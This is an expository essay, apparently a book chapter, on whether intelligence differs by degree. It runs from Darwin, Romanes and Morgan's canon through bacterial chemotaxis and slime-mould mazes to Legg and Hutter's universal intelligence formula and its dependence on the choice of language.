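In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin faced the objection that human bodies might have come from animals but human minds could not. He admitted that the mental difference between a human and the highest ape is enormous. But he thought the interval between an ape and a lamprey (a jawless fish) is much wider, "yet this interval is filled up by numberless gradations". If small steps can cross the wider interval, the narrower one should be no reason to deny that human minds descended from animal minds.

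Most of the chapter describes mental powers that Darwin thought other animals share with us, including curiosity, imitation and emotions such as jealousy. He tested monkeys' curiosity at the Zoological Gardens by placing a live snake in a paper bag in their enclosure. One monkey opened the bag, looked in and dashed away. The others then came one by one to look, frightened but unable to resist. He also reported that people with long experience of animals all agree that individuals of the same species differ greatly in every mental characteristic. His theory needed such differences because natural selection can act only where individuals vary.

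Darwin offered no measure of mental power, and without one it is hard to say which interval is wider. Ranking animals by mental power doesn't show how far apart they are. But his argument loses little without the comparison, because it depends mainly on the claim that large mental differences can arise in small steps.

Darwin's argument was weaker when he treated living people as intermediate steps between apes and Europeans. He ranked those he called savages below Europeans, with fine gradations leading up to Newton and Shakespeare. His own evidence counts against this ranking. Three people from Tierra del Fuego sailed with him on the *Beagle* after some years in England, and he was continually surprised at how closely they resembled the English in most of their mental faculties. If a few years abroad could make so much difference, the contrasts he had noticed were probably learned rather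 than inherited stages between apes and humans.

The real intermediates between apes and humans are extinct, but researchers can estimate their brain size from fossil skulls. Average volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, not much more than a chimpanzee's, to roughly 900 in *Homo erectus* and about 1,350 in people today. The skulls are good evidence that the brain grew gradually, but much weaker evidence of what these ancestors could think.

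### Romanes's fifty levels

Darwin gave his unpublished notes on psychology to George Romanes, who tried to set out the whole series in one diagram in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). Romanes drew the mind as a tree whose trunk rises from the excitability of living matter through reflexes to the will, with intellectual faculties branching off on one side and emotions on the other. Fifty horizontal levels mark how elaborate a faculty is. He listed groups of animals and stages of human development beside the tree, at the levels he thought they had reached.

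| Levels | Animals and other organisms | Human development |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Simple living matter | Egg and sperm before they unite |
| 4–9 | Single-celled organisms | Early embryo |
| 9–14 | Unknown, perhaps extinct animals in which nerves first appeared | Later embryo |
| 14–19 | Jellyfish and their relatives, starfish and sea urchins, segmented worms, lower molluscs | End of embryonic life; the newborn child beside the worms |
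| 20–28 | The remaining animals, up to apes and dogs | Infancy, up to about fifteen months |
| 29–50 | None | Later human development |

Romanes wrote the word "Consciousness" vertically, from level 14 to level 19, because he thought it began too gradually to mark with a single line. He believed consciousness accompanies a delay in responding. When a bird flies up, an experienced sportsman raises his gun almost without awareness, while a novice spends a second taking in the situation. Romanes inferred that consciousness arises when the brain has no ready-made response and must work one out.

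The chart's main problem is that it compares unlike things. Romanes ranked worms by their behaviour, which seemed close to intelligent, but ranked newborn children beside them by their anatomy. He saw no intelligent behaviour in newborns but thought their elaborate nerve centres must count for something. The two are also at different stages of life, since an adult worm can survive on its own and a baby is only starting to develop. Romanes conceded that the faculties on his tree were "abstractions of our own making", and that he had drawn the line for the beginning of sensation arbitrarily. The levels have no common unit, so level 28 is not twice level 14 in any sense that could be checked.

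### Morgan's canon

Romanes argued that we know only our own minds directly and must infer other minds from behaviour that resembles ours. His *Animal Intelligence* was full of reports of clever animals. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan agreed that this analogy was the only method available but distrusted how Romanes used it. According to Rasmussen, Morgan accused Romanes of assuming the presence of mind in his definitions. Romanes treated some instincts as conscious choices that had become automatic over generations, and so assumed a conscious ancestor without having found evidence of one.

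Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule psychologists still call Morgan's canon. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually learn to do it sooner. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

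Edward Thorndike turned this kind of observation into an experiment in 1898. He shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and timed their escapes over many trials. The times usually fell gradually and unevenly, whereas a cat that had suddenly understood the mechanism should have been quick from then on.

Morgan's canon is a rule about evidence, and it doesn't show that animals lack higher faculties. Morgan later added that we may appeal to a higher faculty once we have independent evidence that the animal has it. The canon still relies on a scale, since it needs some faculties to count as lower than others.

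The canon matters more under some definitions of intelligence than others. If intelligence is the capacity to solve problems, Tony showed some of it whether or not he understood the latch. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding has much more reason to ask how he opened it.

### Whether descent rules out a difference of kind

Darwin concluded from the evidence about animals that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Common descent alone doesn't establish this.

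Gradual evolution doesn't show that human minds differ only in degree from those of our ape-like ancestors. If we lined up every generation from one such ancestor to a person now living, each parent and child would have similar minds, and no animal would have given birth to a child with a wholly new sort of mind. But small changes can add up to a new capacity. Bats descend from mammals that could not fly, and flight developed over many generations. It is still a different ability from walking, not a higher degree of it, and a shrew cannot fly at all.

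Gradual descent rules out sharp boundaries if it produced the whole human mind, which some people deny. In 1996, Pope John Paul II accepted that evolution was more than a hypothesis, but he held that God creates each human soul directly and spoke of an "ontological leap" between humans and other animals. Fossils and anatomy can't refute this position, because its defenders accept what this evidence shows about the body. Evidence about what human and animal minds can do is more relevant.

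### Wallace's surplus brain

Romanes wrote in 1883 that evolutionists had divided into two sects over the human mind, one following Darwin and the other Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently. Wallace had argued in 1870 that natural selection can favour only what is useful at the time, yet people in what he called savage societies had brains nearly as large as a philosopher's, though he thought they needed little more than an ape's. He concluded that something other than selection must have prepared the brain for its later uses. In 1889 he added that mathematical and musical talent vary enormously from person to person, whereas the traits that an animal's survival depends on vary much less.

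Wallace, one of the discoverers of natural selection, concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a breeder guides the development of pigeons. He based this conclusion on his belief that humans had more mental ability than they needed to survive.

It is doubtful that hunter-gatherers had larger brains than they needed. Hunting and gathering require people to track animals, remember hundreds of plants, plan for the seasons and keep up with the intentions of everyone in the camp. The brain also uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, despite making up only about 2 per cent of its mass, so selection would tend to shrink a brain that people barely used. And an organ that evolved for one purpose may serve others, as hands that evolved for grasping branches and tools can play the piano. Mathematics could likewise rely on older abilities, which answers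 Wallace's argument in principle but doesn't tell us which abilities those were.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accepted that the human mind evolved but denied that it differs from other minds only in degree. They argued that many animals notice relations between things they perceive, such as one stick being longer than another, but that only humans can reason about relations in the abstract and see that two quite different situations share a structure. For example, we understand that a general's relation to an army is roughly like a conductor's to an orchestra.

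In one test, researchers show an animal a card of identical pictures and then offer it two new cards, one with identical pictures and one with different ones. The right choice is the card that shows the same relation, although its pictures don't match those on the first card. Baboons have learned to do this with sixteen pictures on each card, but they did worse with fewer pictures.

Penn and his colleagues thought such animals were responding to how varied a card looks. Entropy measures this variety:

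H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of pictures of type i. Sixteen identical pictures have H = 0 and sixteen different ones have H = 4. With only two pictures, the values are 0 and 1, so an animal that relies on variety has a much smaller difference to go on. Someone who understands "same" and "different" should find two pictures as easy as sixteen.

In one reply published with the article, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton pointed to scrub jays, which move their hidden food after another jay has watched them hide it, but tend to do so only if they have stolen food themselves. This looks like reasoning from their own case to another bird's. Penn and his colleagues, in keeping with Morgan's canon, thought simpler rules about who was present could explain such behaviour. In another reply, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie suggested that language accounts for much of the difference,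 since chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" are better at matching relations.

If a 2015 result is sound, some non-human animals have at least a little of the ability that Penn and his colleagues attributed only to humans. Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, went on to match relations between pairs without further training. Each card had just two items, so the crows could have gained only a little from judging how varied the items were. Two crows are a small sample, though, and matching pairs is much simpler than constructing a scientific analogy.

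Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that complex language is the only qualitative difference between human and animal intelligence. They propose that achievements such as scientific theories also require invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment, but they find all four in many other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, shape termite-catching tools in several stages, sometimes before they start using them, which suggests that they have the finished form in mind. New Caledonian crows make hooks for catching insects.

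Pothos and Widdows review other people's research and report no new experiments. Their examples are better evidence that animals invent things than that animals make complex inferences, and Penn and his colleagues would dispute the claim about inference. Pothos and Widdows also say that doing science requires an awareness of the limits of one's own understanding, and a crow's skill with hooks is poor evidence of such awareness. They concede that no animal does science and that animals seem to innovate only by gradual trial and error.

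Their exception for language is also large. Someone who believes humans differ from other animals in kind could accept nearly everything they say about crows and chimpanzees and still argue that language is the difference. Gentner and Christie's reply suggests that language made abstract reasoning possible, while Penn and his colleagues thought that an ability to handle abstract relations made language possible. On either view, humans can do something that no other animal has been shown to do, and the evidence doesn't yet settle whether this is a new ability or more of a shared one.

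### A tree with no top

Even if minds differ only in degree, evolution does not arrange living species in a line. Darwin wrote in a private notebook in the 1830s that "it is absurd to talk of one animal being higher than another". He added that people put the animals with the most developed intellects at the top, and that a bee would no doubt choose instinct as the standard. But in *Descent of Man* he writes freely of animals low in the scale.

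In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for treating the results of learning tests on fish, pigeons, rats, cats and monkeys as if they showed how intelligence had developed over time. These animals are all living species at the ends of separate evolutionary branches, so monkeys do not descend from cats, or cats from rats.

Ancestry orders species along a single line of descent, but it does not order living fish, rats and monkeys, because none is an ancestor of the others. The lines leading to lampreys and apes split about 500 million years ago, and both have been evolving ever since, so a living lamprey is not an early stage of an ape. The gradations that Darwin needed occurred in extinct animals, and living animals give only indirect evidence of what the extinct ones were like.

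This criticism weakens Romanes's chart more than Darwin's case for descent. Researchers can still rank species by how well they do on a particular test, as long as they don't mistake the ranking for an evolutionary history. Different tests may give different rankings, and whether any one scale could also cover machines is a separate question.

Separate branches can also evolve similar abilities. Pothos and Widdows cite research finding that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, although the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago. This supports the graded view because it suggests that problem-solving is a general capacity that evolution can produce more than once and in differently organised brains.

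### Whether evolution rewards intelligence

David Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the history of life gives little support to the idea that general intelligence is an especially successful strategy. Brains grew relative to bodies in some lines of mammals over the past 60 million years, but many successful groups show no such trend. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies, flexible diets and burrowing or aquatic habits helped animals survive. Mammals' brains grew afterwards, as mammals spread into the places the dinosaurs had left.

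Klotz also describes evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but that large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have long pregnancies and small litters. So a trait that helps an individual survive can also make its species more likely to go extinct.

Klotz's comparison of how long humans and horseshoe crabs have existed is unfair to humans in one respect. Horseshoe crabs are a whole group, and no single species of them has lasted 450 million years. It would be fairer to compare one species with another, or horseshoe crabs with all mammals. Klotz acknowledges a related bias, that we notice the simple lineages that survived and overlook the many that died out.

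Klotz goes further and claims that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, giving nuclear weapons as an example. Cyanobacteria may be an exception. The oxygen they released more than two billion years ago was poisonous to many microbes of the time, and some geologists think it caused a severe ice age that endangered the cyanobacteria themselves. Klotz's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. Three hundred thousand years is too short to show whether human intelligence will last, and cultural learning may let people avoid dangers that other species could not.

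Locke argued from the creatures below us to the existence of creatures above us, and his argument relied on God's generosity. Evolution replaces part of that premise, because it produces minds of differing ability, and there is no reason the best of them should be the best possible. But evolution doesn't have to produce a mind at every level of ability. It favours a larger brain only where that helps survival and reproduction more than it harms them, so even a long series of lesser minds doesn't guarantee that a greater one will evolve.

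## Problem-solving in bacteria, slime moulds and single cells

Romanes placed single-celled organisms near the bottom of his chart. Biologists in a field called basal cognition now study sensing, memory and decision-making in organisms like these, which have no nervous system. Their reasoning, as Reid (2023) explains in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, is that complex cognition must have evolved from something simpler, so researchers should start with the simplest organisms that show cognition and work up, rather than start with humans and work down.

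### How a bacterium finds food

Biologists know most about *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long. It swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When one or more flagella reverse, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles" into a new, mostly random direction. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* reports that a run typically lasts about a second, at about 20 micrometres per second, and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

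The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so its runs towards the source last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs it drifts towards food, even though it cannot steer. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

The cell therefore needs a way to detect that the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gentle gradient the concentrations at the two ends of a bacterium differ by only one part in 10,000. At low concentrations, there may be about 60 attractant molecules near each end, and that count fluctuates at random by about √60, or roughly 8, which would hide the difference. Macnab and Koshland suspected that bacteria instead compare the present concentration with an earlier one.

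They tested this on *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, by quickly mixing the bacteria into a solution that raised or lowered the concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts them. The mixing took about a fifth of a second, and afterwards the concentration was the same everywhere. Bacteria that compared concentrations at their two ends would have swum normally. But when the serine had risen from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases this lasted as long as five minutes. When it had fallen from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly and took about 12 seconds to recover. The bacteria were therefore responding to the change in concentration over time.

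Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes in *E. coli*. The cells behaved roughly as if they were calculating

signal = (average concentration over the past second) − (average over the three seconds before that).

A steady concentration, however high, gives a signal of zero. A cell can swim up to 80 micrometres in four seconds, so it compares concentrations at points up to forty body lengths apart.

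Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, describe the chemistry that does this.

1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active.
2. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then travels to the motors and makes them reverse. With less active CheA, the cell tumbles less.
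3. Two slower enzymes, CheR and CheB, add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them, which gradually brings CheA back to its usual activity.

The methyl groups lag behind the concentration, so they serve as the cell's memory of what it was a few seconds earlier. Segall, Block and Berg found that mutants with defects in both slow enzymes still responded to the concentration over the past second but no longer compared it with the concentration in the seconds before.

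*E. coli* climbs chemical gradients using very little information. To detect before every tumble whether it was heading up or down the gradient, a bacterium would need about one bit per second. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, found that in gentle gradients *E. coli* acquires only about a hundredth of a bit per second, but climbs at about 66 per cent of the highest speed possible with that much information.

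In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the same group also reported that the cell's signalling pathway captures only about a hundredth of the information available from molecules arriving at its surface. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the physics of those arrivals limited the cell's sensing. The loss matters less than it might seem, because the highest possible climbing speed grows only with the square root of the information. In Endres's *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a simulated cell that used all the information climbed only a few times faster.

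The bacterium's mechanism responds to whatever fits its receptors, although it is natural to describe its goal as food. In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* swam towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical it cannot digest.

### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is also a single cell, but it contains millions of nuclei and can cover 900 square centimetres. Its body is a network of tubes that contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth. It can crawl at up to five centimetres an hour.

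Nakagaki and colleagues (2000), in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, let a slime mould fill a small maze, then put food at two points connected by four routes. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer paths until a single tube remained along the shortest route. It favoured a 33-millimetre path over a 41-millimetre one, but settled on either of two paths measuring 44 and 45 millimetres. They concluded that cells can show "a primitive intelligence".

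The experiment showed that a cell without a brain can find an efficient connection between two places. The mould was not exploring an unknown maze, because its body already occupied every route when researchers added the food. The experiment also did not test learning, and Reid points out that researchers have never given the same individual the same maze twice.

In a different design, Andrew Adamatzky placed the mould at the edge of the maze and an oat flake at the centre. *Slime mould solves maze in one pass ... assisted by gradient of chemo-attractants* (Adamatzky, 2011) explains that chemicals from the food spread along the channels and the mould grows along the gradient. Reid writes that the mould thereby follows the shortest path, but Adamatzky says in *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017) that in his experiments it found only one of the possible paths, not necessarily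 the shortest.

The mould also did less well in a harder maze. Reid and a colleague based the maze on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible routes, and the mould often built connections longer than necessary. When they changed the maze, the mould often withdrew completely and started again, and this time it always found a route of minimal length. Avoiding the slime from its first attempt may have helped.

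### A slime mould and the Tokyo railways

In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero and colleagues (2010) gave the mould the engineering problem of linking many places cheaply without making the network slow or fragile. They arranged 36 pieces of food on a surface 17 centimetres wide to match the positions of cities around Tokyo, and placed the mould at Tokyo's position. Within about 26 hours, it had spread over most of the available surface and then thinned out into a network of tubes. In some trials they shone bright light, which the mould avoids, on the areas that represented mountains, lakes and sea.

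They compared the results with the real railway. The first two measures below are relative to the shortest network that connects all the cities.

| Measure | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | About 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average travel distance between cities | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 20%, or 14% with the lighting |

The mould's networks were about as short and direct as the railway, but considerably more fragile. They also varied from trial to trial.

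Tero and colleagues then wrote a model of how the tubes grow. The flow through a tube is

Q = D(p₁ − p₂)/L,

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its ends, L is its length, and D measures how easily fluid passes through it. For the same difference in pressure, a shorter tube carries more fluid. The tube then changes according to

dD/dt = f(|Q|) − D,

where f increases with the flow. Busy tubes widen, which lets them carry still more, and tubes with little flow waste away. No part of the mould needs a map of the whole network. With well-chosen settings, the model got a better trade-off between robustness and length than either the mould or the railway (a ratio of about 0.7, against about 0.5), with almost the same average travel distance.

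*Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* cites these experiments to claim that some microorganisms solve problems as well as humans or better. That claim is too strong. People built the Tokyo railways over many decades, around mountains and existing towns, and Tero and colleagues remark that most transport networks grew without any clear overall design. Matching such a network is easier than matching engineers who set out to find the best one. Engineers can also work on other problems.

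Reid reviews other experiments in which the mould shows a somewhat wider range of behaviour. It normally avoids food under bright light, but risks the light if that food is at least five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. In another experiment, researchers exposed it to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and it slowed down each time. After three exposures, it also slowed down when the next one was due, although the air had not changed.

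The evidence for learning is less consistent. Moulds that had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine every day for five days gradually stopped hesitating, but they still hesitated at caffeine, so they were not simply tired. In similar experiments with salt, one group found that exposure reduced the mould's avoidance, while another found that exposure increased it. The first group also found that the mould had absorbed salt, which may itself act as the memory.

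### Goals, means and predictions

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, want a definition of intelligence that covers humans and cells but isn't so broad that it explains nothing. They start from a phrase attributed to the American psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". A thirsty person may open a refrigerator, ask a waiter, drink from a river or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a ship.

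James explained the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs over it or finds another way round.

Pezzulo and Levin find this kind of flexibility in newt cells. In a cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule, eight to ten cells normally form a ring around a channel. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, so fewer form a ring of the usual size. If the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself and leaves the channel in the middle. The resulting tubule is the same, although the cells build it by a different mechanism.

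To compare such different systems, they use Levin's "cognitive light cone", which measures how far the goals a system can pursue extend in space and time. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything an event can affect. A bacterium's cone is small because it pursues only nearby sugar over a short time. A person's is much larger, since a person can plan to buy sugar for a cake next week or work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. A cone can also be large in space but small in time, as with a honeybee that may navigate over long distances while planning very little ahead.

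Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligence is fundamentally prediction. In his view, living things survive by modelling their surroundings and by predicting and influencing their own future, and brains and language models do more of the same. A bacterium that keeps swimming because conditions have been improving is in effect predicting that they will keep improving.

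Almost any successful behaviour can look like a prediction afterwards. Someone could say that a plant with deep roots predicts drought, for example. Mistakes are better evidence of prediction. When the slime mould slowed down for cold air that never came, nothing in its surroundings prompted it to slow, so its behaviour reflected stored information about the timing of past events.

### Whether a thermostat qualifies

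Critics object that definitions like these would count even a thermostat as intelligent, because it senses the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats could have beliefs, such as the belief that a room is too cold. The philosopher John Searle replied the following year that any theory that implies this must be false.

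Pezzulo and Levin's definition of a goal makes the objection hard to avoid. They say a goal can be just a preferred state towards which the system moves, whether or not the system knows it has one. At the lowest level, the light cone measures the target of a simple self-regulating system, and a thermostat has such a target.

A related objection is that adaptive behaviour need not involve thought. Solving a maze is not evidence of thought if electric current can also do it. *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016), also by Adamatzky, compares the slime mould with other physical systems that solve mazes, including electric current and flowing liquid. He argues that they all carry out a procedure that C. Y. Lee published for computers in 1961. Something spreads through the maze and establishes how far each point is from the destination, and something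 else then follows the resulting gradient to the destination. Current does this because more of it flows where there is less resistance.

Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* takes the criticism further, arguing that intelligence has never been a single thing, only a convenient way for humans to recognise qualities they value in one another. If so, a scientist who calls a slime mould intelligent has found a resemblance to us, not a shared capacity.

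Defenders of the broad definitions can reply that a concept with degrees can include very low ones. Ice has a temperature, as steam does, and that doesn't make temperature less useful to physicists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for machine intelligence likewise gives every agent a score, however low. The concept isn't empty, because it still easily distinguishes crows from thermostats.

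Another reply is that James's definition requires more than having a target. If the boiler breaks, a thermostat keeps sending the same signal, and it never lights a fire or closes a window. For a similar reason, Pezzulo and Levin doubt that a few lines of code that step through a list of numbers would count as intelligent. But they think researchers must test a system's flexibility by putting obstacles in its way, because it may cope with them in ways its design does not reveal.

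These replies answer the charge of emptiness better than the objection about thought. Reid defines a decision by what an organism can be observed to do, without assuming how it does it. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding can therefore accept every result from the mazes and still deny that the mould is intelligent. Nakagaki asked in Times Higher Education whether slime moulds are intelligent, and left open whether unconscious information processing counts as intelligence.

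### The mould behind the wall

Reid describes an experiment that closely resembles James's story about Romeo. Researchers put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and a source of glucose, with the open end facing the mould. The glucose drew the mould into the trap, and to get out it had to move away from the food.

The mould leaves a trail of slime wherever it goes and normally avoids places already covered in it, so the trail acts as a memory outside its body of where it has been. After exploring the inside of the trap, the mould moved on to clean ground, which led it out and round to the glucose. When the researchers coated the whole dish with slime beforehand, the mould could no longer distinguish its own trail and did much worse.

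Whether this counts as intelligence depends on the definition.

| Definition | Ordinary thermostat | Slime mould in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, varying means (James) | No, it has only one means | Yes, if a new path counts as a new means |
| Cognitive light cone (Levin) | Yes, at the very bottom | Yes, with a goal several centimetres away |
| Prediction (Agüera y Arcas) | No, unless it learns when people come home | Weakly, since old slime is a sign that there is little left to find |
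| Power to grasp universal truths (Aristotle) | No | No |

The answer is least certain under James's definition. The mould changes its path but not its method, which is to follow the food and avoid old slime. In a later experiment, this method was unsuited to complex mazes with long dead ends. A mould that took a wrong turn could not quickly go back because its own trail was in the way, and the slime gave it no advantage. Romeo can change his method as well as his path, for example by borrowing a ladder or sending a letter if the wall is too high to climb.

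James's phrase could mean either a new path or a new method, so a biologist who wants a clear boundary has to define it. If a new path is enough, the mould is intelligent in a small way, and so perhaps is a bacterium that tumbles until it happens to get round a grain of sand. If intelligence requires a new method, the mould probably isn't intelligent, but the newt's kidney cells may be.

### A longer range below us

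If intelligence is problem-solving, Darwin's series of gradations extends far below the lamprey, to bacteria and slime moulds, which have no nerve cells. These organisms also show that some problem-solving can occur in materials and arrangements very different from those of brains, which makes it harder to insist that only brains can do it.

But as with Locke's fish and birds, a longer series below us is not by itself evidence of anything above us.

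## Measuring organisms, people and machines by one formula

Romanes ranked animals on fifty levels that had no common unit. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that would score any organism, person or machine on one scale. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

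### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which comes up half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and a player can find this out by keeping count. The player is the agent, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward.

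The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments, so an environment can represent a game of chess, a maze or an exam. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1 and write V(π, μ) for the average total agent π would collect in environment μ. They consider only computable environments, whose probabilities a program could calculate, and point out that no known law of physics violates this condition.

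Even a bacterium can count as an agent whose actions are runs and tumbles. But someone has to decide what its reward is, because nothing in physics marks some states of the world as rewards. Comparisons between people and machines have the same problem. In Chen's example, an AI agent playing a puzzle game pursues the highest score, while a person gives up some points to enjoy the game more, so the person's lower score partly reflects a different aim.

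### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter could not give all computable environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. They weight each one by its complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a record of a trillion coin tosses would reproduce that record, so its K is very high.

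The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ with capped rewards.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment whose intricate patterns give it a high K, but where the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

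Narrow specialists score badly on this formula. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner would outscore it. This learner records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, takes the best action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. A learner that also remembers the previous round scores higher still, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings reward.

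Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, but researchers can approximate K. Legg and Hutter describe a test by José Hernández-Orallo that grades letter puzzles using a related measure, which also accounts for a program's running time. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which interleaves two series, has a complexity of 12. The test gave plausible results when people took it, but it covers only part of what the formula does, because the letters do not respond to the test-taker's actions.

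### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn the following rewards in them.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |

Their scores are

specialist: 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 + 0/32 = 0.2375

generalist: 0.7/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.303

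The generalist wins, although its best performance, in C, adds less than 0.03 to its total.

The length of a program depends on the language it is in, however. Another language might have a ready-made command for A, so that A takes only 1 bit, while B and C take 5 bits each. The weights are then 1/2, 1/32 and 1/32, and the scores become

specialist: 0.9/2 + 0.1/32 + 0/32 ≈ 0.453

generalist: 0.7/2 + 0.8/32 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.403

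The agents behave exactly as before, but now the specialist wins.

A standard theorem limits how much complexity can change when it is measured in a different language. A program in one language will run in the other if a translator comes first, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to the complexity. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 2 bits. But because K is an exponent, a change of 2 bits can change a weight by a factor of four, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰.

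Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference language could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that for any agent that follows a program, even one that does nothing, there is a language that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

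The proof works much like the example, where a short description of A moved weight to the environment that suited the specialist. Leike and Hutter choose a routine and describe an environment that behaves normally while an agent follows the routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then construct a language in which this environment has a very short program, so it receives nearly all the weight and following the routine is nearly optimal. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

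Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural. To find one, Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of universal computers based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such ranking exists. We could require short translators to and from some trusted language, but we would still have to decide which language to trust.

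An agent that dominates another scores higher in every language, because all the weights are positive. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives one of them full reward from then on and the other none, and another environment does the reverse. Dominance is therefore useful only for a limited list of domains, which someone has to choose.

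### Whether simplicity deserves extra weight

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to favouring simple environments in any language. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that people disagree widely about what "simple" means, and that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where elementary particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals.

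The examples from nature are weaker than the rest of the objection. K measures the length of the rules that produce something, and a few short rules can produce an intricate result. A universe full of galaxies and mammals could therefore have a low K.

Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity by pointing to intelligence tests. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula

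2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and then gives 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because it follows from the simpler rule. In their view, a measure of intelligence should therefore reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

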